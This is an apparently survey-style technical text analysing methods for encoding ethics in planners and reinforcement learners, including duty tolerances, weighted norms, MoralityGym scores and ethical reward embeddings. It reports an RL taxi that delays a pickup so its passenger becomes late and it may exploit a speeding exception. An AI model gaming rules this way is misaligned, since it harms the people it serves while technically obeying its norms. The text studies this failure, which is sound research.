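Svegliato and colleagues tested the three encodings on a simulated self-driving car, which meets light pedestrian traffic on a road with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. The speed limit is 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. The car drives 10 miles per hour below the limit (low speed), at the limit (normal speed) or 10 above it (high speed). Turning takes 5 seconds, and accelerating takes 2 seconds for every 10 miles per hour gained. With no moral principle, the car takes the shortest route at high speed.

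For divine command theory, the researchers defined "hazardous" states as any driving at high speed, and "inconsiderate" states as driving at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. They forbade either the hazardous states alone or both kinds. Under prima facie duties, the car neglects its duty of careful operation in any hazardous or inconsiderate state, and its duty of smooth operation when it drives at low speed in light traffic. In the "cautious" trajectories for virtue ethics, the car drives at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. In the "proactive" ones, it avoids highways and two populated places, the school and the college.

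The table gives the price of morality for three trips, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

| Theory | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divine command | Hazardous states forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Hazardous and inconsiderate states forbidden | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
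| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious trajectories | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive trajectories | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious trajectories add exactly as much travel time as the full set of forbidden states on all three trips. A car can drive at low, normal or high speed, in light or heavy traffic. The full forbidden set rules out high speed in any traffic and normal speed in heavy traffic. The cautious trajectories also rule out low speed in light traffic, but a planner that minimizes travel time never chooses that option anyway, so both theories produce the same driving.

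Duties with a tolerance of zero would produce it too. Driving at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic satisfies both duties, so they never conflict, although Ross devised his theory largely to deal with conflicts. Low speed in light traffic takes longer and incurs a penalty, so the planner gains nothing by neglecting smooth operation. It uses the entire tolerance for careless driving, only to arrive sooner.

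If the loss at zero tolerance is 21.13% on the first trip, the first three units of tolerance reduce it by 5.06 percentage points, the next three by 4.11 and the last three by 4.05. The reductions also shrink on the other trips. A planner of this kind uses its tolerance first where a unit of penalty saves the most time, and then where it saves less.

The differences between rows therefore come from the designer's settings, not from the theories. Duties cause a larger loss than the smaller forbidden set at a tolerance of 3, but a smaller loss on the first two trips at a tolerance of 6. The large losses in the last row aren't specific to virtue ethics either, since a designer could equally have added highways, the school and the college to the forbidden states. On one trip, avoiding them replaces a route of three roads with one of five.

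The last row also conflicts with the definition of alignment. An action passes if any trajectory contains it, so adding trajectories can't take options away from the car, and the price of morality should stay the same or fall. Svegliato and colleagues report that it rises, from 22.35% to 94.43% on the second trip. The experiment most likely required the car to be cautious and proactive at once, so each exemplar had both traits and there were fewer trajectories. The printed formula doesn't impose that requirement.

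### Pedestrians as a traffic level

The task model represents pedestrians only through a two-valued traffic level, which doesn't record how many people are on the road, who they are or whether one of them is stepping off the kerb. Heavy traffic is equally likely on highways and city streets, and how the car drives doesn't change that probability.

The moral rules can't make finer distinctions than this description does. "Low speed" means 10 below the limit, which is 65 miles per hour on a highway. A car that passes heavy pedestrian traffic at 65 therefore avoids every state in the full forbidden set, neglects neither duty and matches the cautious exemplars. Only the setting that avoids highways prevents this. Yet a car that does 35 on a city street in light traffic enters a forbidden state. A designer could fix the problem by defining the rules in terms of actual speed, but couldn't detect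 it from the price of morality, which measures only the car's lost time.

Nashed and colleagues observe that a list of duties implicitly determines whose interests count. In their example, a duty to stay in lane protects the driver, passengers and other motorists, but may not reflect what cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers want. Similarly, the penalty for careful operation depends on pedestrian traffic, so it doesn't change when a cyclist is on a road with few pedestrians.

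### Half the time through the corridor

As with the van and the school, a tolerance can make the best policy random. Suppose the hospital robot incurs a penalty of 1 for using the occupied corridor and has a tolerance of 0.5. As before, $x$ is the occupancy of the corridor and $y$ that of the detour. The program is

$$\max\ 10x+7y\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y=1,\quad x\le0.5,\quad x,y\ge0.$$

The solution is $x=y=0.5$. The robot takes the corridor half the time, and the task value is $0.5\times10+0.5\times7=8.5$.

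Forbidden states and moral trajectories remove actions, leaving an ordinary planning problem that has a best policy without randomness. A tolerance instead limits a sum, so the planner may take an action with a probability between zero and one. In general, one tolerance requires randomness in at most one state. At a corner of the feasible region, there are no more positive unknowns than binding equations. The flow conditions supply one equation for each state the policy visits, and the tolerance adds one more. Each visited state therefore has one chosen action, except that at most one state has a second.

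The car's published policy for a tolerance of 9 fits this pattern. On the first road, Gray Street, the car chooses randomly between normal and high speed when pedestrian traffic is light. Everywhere else, the traffic it detects determines its speed.

The limit of 0.5 protects patient A only on average. The corridor lowers A's well-being by 4 units, so A loses either 4 or nothing on each delivery, for an average of 2. Over ten independent deliveries, the robot has a 5.5% chance of using the corridor eight times or more. In their comparison with fairness research, Nashed and colleagues make the general point that constraints can guarantee behaviour in each instance, but a constraint on expected behaviour may give no guarantee about individual decisions.

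The policy would also be hard to explain to either patient. On Monday the robot wakes A, and on Tuesday, in the same circumstances, it goes around and B waits for the medicine, only because a random number came out differently. For Ross, whether an act is right depends on its whole nature, so two deliveries that are alike in every relevant respect should be equally right or wrong.

A coin toss can be fair when two patients have equally strong claims and the robot can spare only one of them, because it gives each an equal chance. The odds in the hospital's lottery, however, come from dividing the tolerance by the penalty, and do not depend on A's loss of 4 or B's gain of 5. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot would use the corridor one time in five, although nothing about the patients had changed.

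A hospital that dislikes the lottery could require a policy without randomness. The robot would then always take the detour, for a value of 7, which is 1.5 less than with the lottery. The robot could instead use the corridor every other day. A would be disturbed just as often but would know when to expect it. The state would then have to record which route the robot took last time.

Rounding the solution to remove the randomness can push the expected penalty over the tolerance. Svegliato and colleagues' proof sketch recovers a non-random policy by choosing the action with the largest occupancy in each state. If the tolerance is 0.6, the solver sets $x=0.6$ and $y=0.4$, so this rule sends the robot through the corridor every time, and the expected penalty is 1. To reliably get a non-random policy that stays within the tolerance, the developer has to exclude random policies before solving,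 which generally makes the problem much harder.

### Who bears a pooled penalty

The duty constraint adds all penalties together, regardless of who is affected. Suppose the hospital has another corridor, where patient C is resting. Going past C has a task value of 9.9 and also incurs a penalty of 1. With a pooled tolerance of 0.5, the robot disturbs A half the time and takes the detour the other half. It never goes past C, because A's corridor is worth 0.1 more.

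Separate limits of 0.25 for each patient would divide the burden. The robot would pass A a quarter of the time, pass C a quarter of the time and otherwise take the detour. Its task value would be

$$0.25\times10+0.25\times9.9+0.5\times7=8.475.$$

Sharing the disturbance between two people worsens task performance by 0.025 units. The expected number of disturbances is still 0.5, so the two policies are equally good under the pooled constraint, and the planner chooses the one that puts all the disturbance on A.

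The car's policy concentrates the burden in the same way. With a tolerance of 9, it neglects careful operation only on Gray Street, where it sometimes speeds in light pedestrian traffic and always drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. On the other roads, it drives as carefully as the strictest settings require. Driving 10 miles per hour over the limit for one mile saves about 41 seconds on a city street but less than 6 on a highway. If the penalty is the same on both, a planner will give up careful driving on slow streets first, and in a real city those are the streets where people walk.

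Ross's main complaint against theories that only add up good was that they neglect "the highly personal character of duty". He thought it matters who receives a benefit, for instance whether it is someone to whom we have made a promise. A designer can respect this up to a point by listing a separate duty to each person, but the single sum then merges those duties again. Keeping them apart takes a separate limit for each person:

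$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\phi_i(s')\le\tau_i\quad\text{for each person } i,$$

where $\phi_i(s')$ is the penalty for neglecting duties to person $i$ in state $s'$. These constraints are still linear, but the designer has to choose more numbers, and more limits make it likelier that no policy meets them all. Several tolerances can also require randomness in several states.

Researchers have rarely studied how such burdens are distributed in practice. Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous empirical work on the harms of deployed sequential decision-making systems, including who is harmed. Most evaluations count broken rules. In the driving model, a designer couldn't set a limit for each pedestrian because the model doesn't represent individual pedestrians. The closest protection is a limit for each road, which would at least stop the car from using its whole allowance on Gray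 Street.

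## Norms, priorities and reasons

A penalty attached to a state applies whenever the robot is in that state, but many everyday rules concern order and timing, such as "Don't speak to someone until they have finished their phone call." Rules also conflict, so a planner that follows several needs a way to decide which to break.

### Weighted norms and the vacuum robot

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) write each norm as a pair $\langle w,\varphi\rangle$. The weight $w$ is a positive number, and $\varphi$ is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{robotDamaged}$ means that the robot is undamaged at every step.

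For each norm, a small automaton reads the robot's history one step at a time and keeps track of whether the formula can still come true. The planner works with the combined state of the world and all the automata, so it has the memory of past events that occupancy measures lack. At every step, it chooses an ordinary action and also decides, norm by norm, whether to keep or suspend each one. If it suspends a norm, the automaton skips that step and the planner pays $w$. The best plan has the lowest expected value of

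$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i\ \text{suspended at}\ t}w_i.$$

The test case is a simulated vacuum robot in two rooms, with a person who moves between them at random. The robot should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid talking to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and not injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99.

The robot can't always keep the rooms clean, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. If cleanliness were a hard constraint, the system would be unrealizable. Here the robot suspends the norm while it recharges. When it finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, for a penalty of $1+0.99+0.9801=2.9701$ instead of 200. Broken glass is more urgent because the person has a 0.125 chance of walking into the room at each step, so ignoring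 the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least $1+0.125\times40{,}000=5{,}001$. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, even though this damages it.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8 when it arrives. Giving the warning and then leaving the glass on the floor forever costs

$$5\times0.99\times0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.99}=103.96.$$

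This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. But the result depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the same plan would total 203.98, and vacuuming would have the lower total. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. At 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen 528 steps from now counts for less than immediate damage to the robot.

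Svegliato and colleagues object that this approach can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because real-valued weights define both task completion and ethical compliance. That is accurate for the vacuum robot, whose task is itself one of the weighted norms. A permanently dirty room carries a penalty of 100, so the robot would accept up to a 1 in 400 chance of an immediate injury to prevent it. The general method can also handle a separate task reward, which it pursues only after minimising violations. The task reward then can't outweigh the norms, but the norms can still outweigh each other. The same is true of prima facie duties that share one tolerance.

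Like penalties in a reward, weighted norms never make a system unrealizable, so developers get no warning before deployment. But a robot already in a room with broken glass has to act, and weighted norms still let it choose an action.

The model represents the person as a random process with labels such as "injured" and "talking". The injury norm covers everybody but has a single weight, so a step in which five people are hurt receives the same penalty, 40,000, as a step in which one is. A designer could write a separate copy of the norm for each person, but computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms for every ordinary action, and 20 would give over a million.

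### Ranking norms instead of weighing them

A designer can rank avoiding injuries above cleanliness so that the two don't compete. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), an agent's values have priority levels. The planner compares two plans on the top level first and uses lower levels only to break ties, so no amount of cleaning makes up for an injury. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker extend ranked values to settings with other agents. How well a plan turns out can then depend on what the others do, so they define an optimistic way to compare plans, a pessimistic way and two based on the responsibility the agent can anticipate.

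Rankings give odd results when outcomes are uncertain. If a planner ranks the probability of injury first, it will give up cleaning altogether to reduce that probability from two in a billion to one in a billion. A fixed order also can't rank quiet above speed at night but below it in an emergency, unless the designer writes those conditions into the norms.

### Supervisors that filter and judges that label

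In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a good policy by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. A normative supervisor is a separate component that applies rules to such an agent. Some supervisors are filters that remove forbidden actions and leave the learner to choose from the rest. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) points out two weaknesses of filters. Like ethical governors, they ignore the later consequences of an action that is legal now. And if every action is illegal, the learner has no basis for choosing the least bad one, because it has only learned about task reward.

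Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, uses a judge instead. After the agent acts, the judge returns −1 for each norm the agent has violated. For every state and action, the agent learns $Q_R$, the expected task reward, and $Q_V$, the expected total of these violation signals. It keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and picks the one with the highest $Q_R$ among them.

In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi sees a customer at the roadside and a parking spot nearby.

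| Action | Expected reward $Q_R$ | Expected violations $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives to the parking spot at 50. Alcaraz advises against subtracting violations from the reward, because a large enough reward could outweigh them.

The judge also decides whether a norm applies in the circumstances, using arguments from "avatars", which are models of stakeholders such as the taxi company and the police. One argument can defeat another. For example, stopping on the road is forbidden, but the company's avatar supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the ban. The police avatar then supplies the argument that there is parking nearby, which defeats the company's argument and restores the ban. This method allows for exceptions that a fixed ranking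 would miss.

Alcaraz trained the taxi on a 10-by-10 grid for two million steps. It learned to obey all three of its norms and earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. In a second version of the grid, making the customer wait did not reduce the taxi's reward. There, a passenger who is in the taxi in the evening counts as late, and lateness lifts the speed limit. The taxi learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could speed, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. The taxi violated no norms, but it made a passenger late in order to use an exception that presumably exists to help late passengers. The model represents the customer as an item to collect and does not record how long they have waited.

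A more flexible variant accepts any action whose $Q_V$ is within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 1, the taxi cut across a pavement once to earn more. A tolerance on duties covers the whole plan, but this margin applies to each decision separately, so a long trip could include many violations.

Avatars give people a role they don't have in the other models, because a stakeholder can influence when a norm applies. But someone has to choose the stakeholders, and those in the experiments include the taxi company and the police, with nobody representing the pedestrians on the pavement.

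### Reasons on a bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) gives the learner reasons for its duties. The learner is a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People walk around the area and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also knock people off the bridge by bumping into them.

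The robot reasons with default rules, which lead from a fact to a duty unless a rule with higher priority gets in the way:

- Someone is on the bridge, so don't push them off.
- Someone is in the water, so rescue them.

The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge", which is a program in the experiments but could be a group of stakeholders. If the robot passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule. It learns priorities the same way. In the first experiments, the robot acquired its rules from this feedback and acted on the duties that followed from them.

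To fulfil its duty not to push people, the robot has a shield that blocks dangerous moves. Its duty to rescue a person in the water takes a whole sequence of moves, which a shield can't produce by blocking bad ones, so a neural network trained for rescues takes over from the delivery policy.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain why a reason is more than a number in a reward function. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The promise is outweighed, but it is still a reason, and it helps explain why you feel you should apologise. Rewards only add up, so in the hospital example, −4 for patient A and +5 for patient B become +1, which doesn't show A's loss. A robot with default rules still has the rule about resting patients and the fact that A was resting, so it could tell a nurse or come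 back later to check on A.

However, these reasons don't account for how many people are affected. "Someone is on the bridge" is true whether one person is there or six. If rescue has priority, the two rules don't stop the robot from knocking six people into the water to rescue one. Dargasz considers a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another and finds its action arguably justifiable, but also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

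### Morality chains

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, combine ranked norms with a numerical score. They define a norm as a tuple $\langle\phi,\rho_\phi,f,\mathcal{D}\rangle$:

- The signature $\phi$ is a label for a pattern of behaviour or an outcome, such as "the agent harms someone by pushing them".
- The adherence function $\rho_\phi(\pi)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far policy $\pi$ shows that pattern.
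- The force $f$ is the norm's priority, and no two norms may have the same force.
- The modality $\mathcal{D}$ states whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the pattern.

A policy's score on one norm, $M_N(\pi)$, is $\rho_\phi(\pi)$ for a prescription and $1-\rho_\phi(\pi)$ for a prohibition. A morality chain lists norms $N_1,\dots,N_k$ from the greatest force to the least, and the overall score is a weighted average:

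$$\mathcal{M}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,M_{N_i}(\pi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_k=1,\qquad w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j+1\Bigr)$$

The number $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. With two norms and $\beta=0.01$, the upper norm's weight is $(1+1)/0.01=200$ and the lower norm's is 1. The weights grow quickly in longer chains, and in the longest one that Rosen and colleagues test, which has seven norms, the top norm's weight is about 2.1 trillion times the bottom norm's.

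Their main example is a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The robot can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three people instead, or push one bystander in front of it. One norm prohibits personal harm, meaning harm by pushing, and the other prohibits deaths, which it measures as a fraction of five. The formula gives these scores for the two possible orders:

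| Action | Deaths | Score with personal harm ranked first | Score with deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each priority order selects the action it should. But when personal harm ranks first, a robot that lets all five people die scores 0.995, and saving two lives raises the score by only 0.002.

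The ranking holds for differences of at least $\beta$, but for smaller differences a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a higher-ranked one. A 0.1% chance of pushing someone carries a penalty of $200\times0.001=0.2$ weighted points, which equals what the robot gains by saving one of the five. So the objection to real-valued weights still applies, though only to small probabilities.

### Five learners and 98 dilemmas

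The benchmark contains 98 such problems on small grids with trolleys, levers and characters. The robot can move in four directions, stay put or interact, which means pulling a lever or pushing a character, depending on what is next to it. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. The environment reports moral violations separately from this reward.

Rosen and colleagues use four chains. The utility chain minimises the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots. The dual-process chain is named after a psychological theory in which a quick aversion to direct harm operates alongside slower calculation. It ranks norms for humans first, then animals, then robots, and within each group ranks avoiding personal harm above minimising the number harmed. The other two chains are versions of these with an added norm against harm to the agent itself.

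The table compares the average scores of five learners. One acts at random. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm that learns from the task reward alone. Shaped PPO subtracts a moral cost from that reward. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) are designed to keep the moral cost below a limit, PPO-Lagrangian by adjusting a penalty weight during training.

| Chain | Environment | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
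|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | SwitchStandard | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Utility | Switch5 | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.033 | 0.610 | 0.816 |
| Utility | Switch7 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Utility | Switch2Trolley4Track | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.608 | 0.834 |
| Utility | PushOrSwitch | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Utility | Push2OrSwitch | 0.540 | 0.229 | 0.042 | 0.906 | 0.944 |
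| Utility, agent harm | SwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Utility, agent harm | PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.797 | 0.471 | 0.764 | 0.831 | 0.958 |
| Dual-process | PushStandard | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Dual-process | PushOrSwitch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Dual-process | Push2OrSwitch | 0.553 | 0.454 | 0.324 | 0.740 | 0.927 |
| Dual-process, agent harm | PushSelfSacrifice | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
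| Dual-process, agent harm | Push3SelfSacrifice | 0.475 | 0.115 | 0.261 | 0.642 | 0.972 |
| Dual-process, agent harm | PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

Shaped PPO has the best result in every row, which counts against the view that ethics should stay out of the reward. But the comparison puts the constrained learners at a disadvantage. Rosen and colleagues set these learners' cost limit to zero, which no policy can meet in the trolley example because every option kills somebody. Shaped PPO's training signal also closely resembles the test, since the moral cost uses the same norms and weights as the final score.

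### A random policy that scores 0.955

In PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice, under the dual-process chain with agent harm, the random policy scores 0.955 and CPO scores 0.849. The random policy also beats CPO in PushSelfSacrifice. The weights explain much of this. In every variant of these two environments, the top norm prohibits personal harm, and with $\beta=0.01$ it accounts for about 99% of the score. The robot breaks this norm only if it stands next to a character and causes harm by pushing, which a robot moving at random will seldom do. The rates of personal harm in PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice can be estimated from the scores, at about 4% of episodes for the random policy and 15% for CPO. A robot that never moved would score about 0.99, regardless of how many people the trolley killed.

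Averaging over variants also distorts the results, because each variant's score includes only the norms that the robot's choices can affect. In a variant with only robots, the top remaining norm prohibits personal harm to robots, so pushing a robot to its destruction loses about 99% of the score. Pushing a human loses the same amount in a variant with humans. The two therefore count equally in the average, although the chain ranks humans far above robots. Rosen and colleagues report that CPO had perfect scores on this chain's human norms, so it probably lost to the random policy by pushing animals and robots.

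Passivity may explain other scores too. In PushStandard, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing a character. Personal harm is the top norm in six of the twelve variants. In the other six, pushing an animal or a robot would save humans, so human harm is the top norm. A robot that never pushed a character would score about 0.99 in the first six variants and 0.01 in the other six, averaging about 0.50. The random policy, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian all scored between 0.508 and 0.520.

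The metric implements a strict ranking correctly, but as a result its single number gives almost no information about any norm except the top one. The separate scores that Rosen and colleagues also publish are more informative. A robot that stands still would be a useful sixth baseline. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings also can't represent tragic dilemmas, where the conflicting norms have equal force.

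### Duties that do not depend on preferences

MoralityGym represents a person as a position, a flag for harm, a head count and a type. Five people standing together are one entry with a head count of 5. The type determines whose harm matters more, with humans above animals and animals above robots. The robot can't distinguish a bystander who would volunteer to stop the trolley from one who is begging it not to push. The training cost counts a violation of the norm against pushing only once per episode, so after the robot has harmed one person that way, harming another adds nothing to the cost under that norm, though the additional death still counts under a lower one.

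This looks like a poor description of a person, but we have many duties to people whatever they prefer. A robot shouldn't push a bystander in front of a trolley, however strongly or weakly the bystander objects, and it should rescue a drowning person without first asking how much they want to live. Preferences can also be a bad guide to what people deserve. A patient who has got used to being woken at night, or who is too polite to complain, has as good a claim to sleep as one who complains loudly, but a planner that went by stated preferences would give the quiet patient less.

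Norms also let a designer act on a duty without deciding what justifies it. Knoks and Slavkovik note that a utilitarian could explain why the fact that people are dying is a reason to help them by pointing to the bad consequences of not helping, while a Kantian could point to a failure to respect dignity. Both can accept the rule about rescuing people from the water.

Other duties depend on what the person wants, or at least on what they have agreed to. For example, a friend can release you from a promise. Under its norm against interrupting, the vacuum robot treats a caller who has asked it to speak up the same as one who hasn't. Adding one more label, "has given permission", would fix this without giving the model a full set of preferences.

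Labels help less when duties to different people conflict. In the hospital, a norm against disturbing resting patients protects A, and a norm requiring prompt medicine protects B. The planner follows whichever norm the designer ranks higher, whether B would gain 5 units or 50. The designer could add exceptions for urgent medicine and for patients in severe pain, but each exception requires the designer to judge in advance how much is at stake for each patient.

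## Ethical values as extra rewards

The best learner in MoralityGym subtracted a moral penalty from its task reward, but the penalty was not guaranteed to be large enough to stop it misbehaving when misbehaviour earned a high task reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to calculate a large enough weight from the model. The designer describes the task and the ethical requirements as separate rewards in a multi-objective MDP, and the weight is used to combine them into a single reward. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find the best policy.

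The researchers call this last step an ethical embedding. It mixes ethics into the reward, which Svegliato and colleagues advise against, but nobody has to guess how to weigh ethical rewards against task rewards.

### Three rewards

The reward vector has three entries, $(R_0, R_N, R_E)$. The individual reward $R_0$ scores the machine's performance on its task. The normative reward $R_N$ is zero or negative and penalizes norm violations. The evaluative reward $R_E$ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. Each has its own value function, $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$.

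Ethics is represented by two rewards, one normative and one evaluative, because some acts, such as giving to charity, are good without being required (philosophers call these supererogatory). Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, therefore define a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms plus a function that scores actions from −1 to 1. Doing something prohibited, or failing to do something obligatory, gives a normative reward of −1. An action with a positive score receives that score as its evaluative reward. An action that is blameworthy but permitted receives no reward or penalty.

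A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either ethical entry:

$$V_N^{\pi}=\max_{\rho}V_N^{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_E^{\pi}=\max_{\rho}V_E^{\rho}$$

An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if it has the highest $V_0$ of all ethical policies. The machine therefore pursues its task only in ways the ethical requirements allow.

This definition defeats much of the purpose of having an evaluative reward. Supererogatory acts are supposed to be optional, but a robot that breaks no norms and does nine of ten possible good deeds doesn't count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the theoretical guarantees.

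### Finding the smallest weight

The embedding gives the learner the single reward

$$R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E),$$

where $w$ is the ethical weight. The aim is to find the smallest $w$ above which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

In the hospital, suppose that using the occupied corridor breaks a norm and that there are no praiseworthy acts. Each route has a task value and an ethical value, $(10,-1)$ for the corridor and $(7,0)$ for the detour. Their totals are $10-w$ and $7$, so the detour has the higher total if $w>3$. If $w=3$, the routes tie and the learner could settle on either.

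With more policies, each policy's total can be drawn as a straight line against $w$. The line starts at the policy's task value, and its slope is the policy's ethical value. The ethical-optimal policy has the steepest upward slope, or the gentlest downward one, so its line eventually lies above that of every less ethical policy. The weight has to be larger than the value of $w$ at the last point where the ethical-optimal line crosses another.

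The algorithm finds that crossing in three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, which contains the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights.
2. On the hull, find the value vector with the highest ethical value, $V^*$, and the one with the next highest, $V'$.
3. Choose a weight that satisfies

$$w>\frac{V'_0-V^*_0}{(V^*_N+V^*_E)-(V'_N+V'_E)}.$$

The inequality must hold in every state. The 2021 version compares $V^*$ with every other point on the hull, while the 2022 version compares it only with the second-best point.

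The second most ethical policy has to be chosen from those on the hull, because choosing it from all policies can give too low a weight. Suppose the robot can also go through a waiting room, with a task value of 8 and an ethical value of −0.5. This is the second most ethical route, and comparing it with the detour gives a weight just above $(8-7)/0.5=2$. But at a weight of 2.1, the corridor has a total value of 7.9 and the detour 7, so the robot would use the corridor. The waiting room isn't on the hull, because no weight makes it the best route. Without it, the second most ethical route is the corridor, and the threshold is again 3.

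Computing the hull takes most of the effort. According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, it takes on the order of $n\log n$ times as long as solving an ordinary MDP, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof relies on the MDP being finite, and so having finitely many deterministic policies. For each unethical policy, there is a weight at which an ethical policy overtakes it, and the largest of these weights is enough for all of them.

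That weight can be very large. If the corridor had only a one-in-a-million chance of disturbing anybody, its vector would be $(10,-0.000001)$, and the weight would have to exceed 3 million. The embedding reproduces a strict ranking of ethics above the task, so it gives the same odd results when risks are tiny.

The proof also assumes that an ethical policy exists. This is a strong assumption because a single policy has to achieve both the best $V_N$ and the best $V_E$. Suppose the hospital adds an evaluative reward of 1 for bringing patient B's medicine promptly. The detour now has the better $V_N$ and the corridor has the better $V_E$, so neither route is ethical. The algorithm, as printed, doesn't check for this. It adds the two ethical values, which sum to zero for both routes, so the robot takes the corridor, and increasing the weight on ethics doesn't change its route to help patient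 A.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But the hospital's rewards would conflict in the same way in a case that is hardly a dilemma, such as one where B stood to gain 50 units and A to lose 4.

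The two versions also differ when the detour closes. The 2021 version required an ethical policy to have the best achievable normative value, so a robot with no other route could use the corridor and still count as ethical. The 2022 version required a normative value of zero, so closing the detour leaves no ethical policy, much like an unrealizable ECAS. The stricter definition seems better for a robot meant for deployment, since the developer gets a warning.

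Even when an ethical policy exists, the guarantee covers only optimal policies in the model that produced the weight. If the delivery becomes more urgent, somebody has to recalculate the weight. Until the learner finds an optimal policy, it learns by breaking norms and receiving the penalties, so a designer would want to train it in simulation.

### The public civility game

The first test is a small grid on which two agents walk to work. Rubbish blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the right agent, or take it to a bin. The left agent receives 20 points at its destination and loses 1 for every step before that. Hitting the other agent breaks a norm, and using the bin is praiseworthy. Those two acts are worth −10 and +10 in the 2021 version, and −1 and +1 in the 2022 version.

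The hull contains three policies in each version. The Unethical agent ignores ethics, the Regimented agent avoids hitting anyone, and the Ethical agent always uses the bin.

| Policy | 2021 values $(V_0,V_N,V_E)$ | Best for $w$ | 2022 values $(V_0,V_N+V_E)$ | Best for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | (4.67, −10, 0) | 0 to 0.24 | (4.67, −0.5) | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented | (2.27, 0, 0) | 0.24 to 0.7 | (1.43, 0.12) | 5.2 to 7 |
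| Ethical | (0.59, 0, 2.4) | above 0.7 | (0.59, 0.24) | above 7 |

The required weight is ten times larger in the 2022 version because the ethical rewards are ten times smaller. In both versions, using the bin has to earn just over 7 points. This supports the complaint by Ramirez and colleagues that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own.

The seemingly large differences in individual value represent very little time. With the 2022 discount factor of 0.7, a value of 4.67 corresponds to arriving after three steps, 2.27 to four steps and 0.59 to five. Being civil takes the agent two steps longer than being thoughtless.

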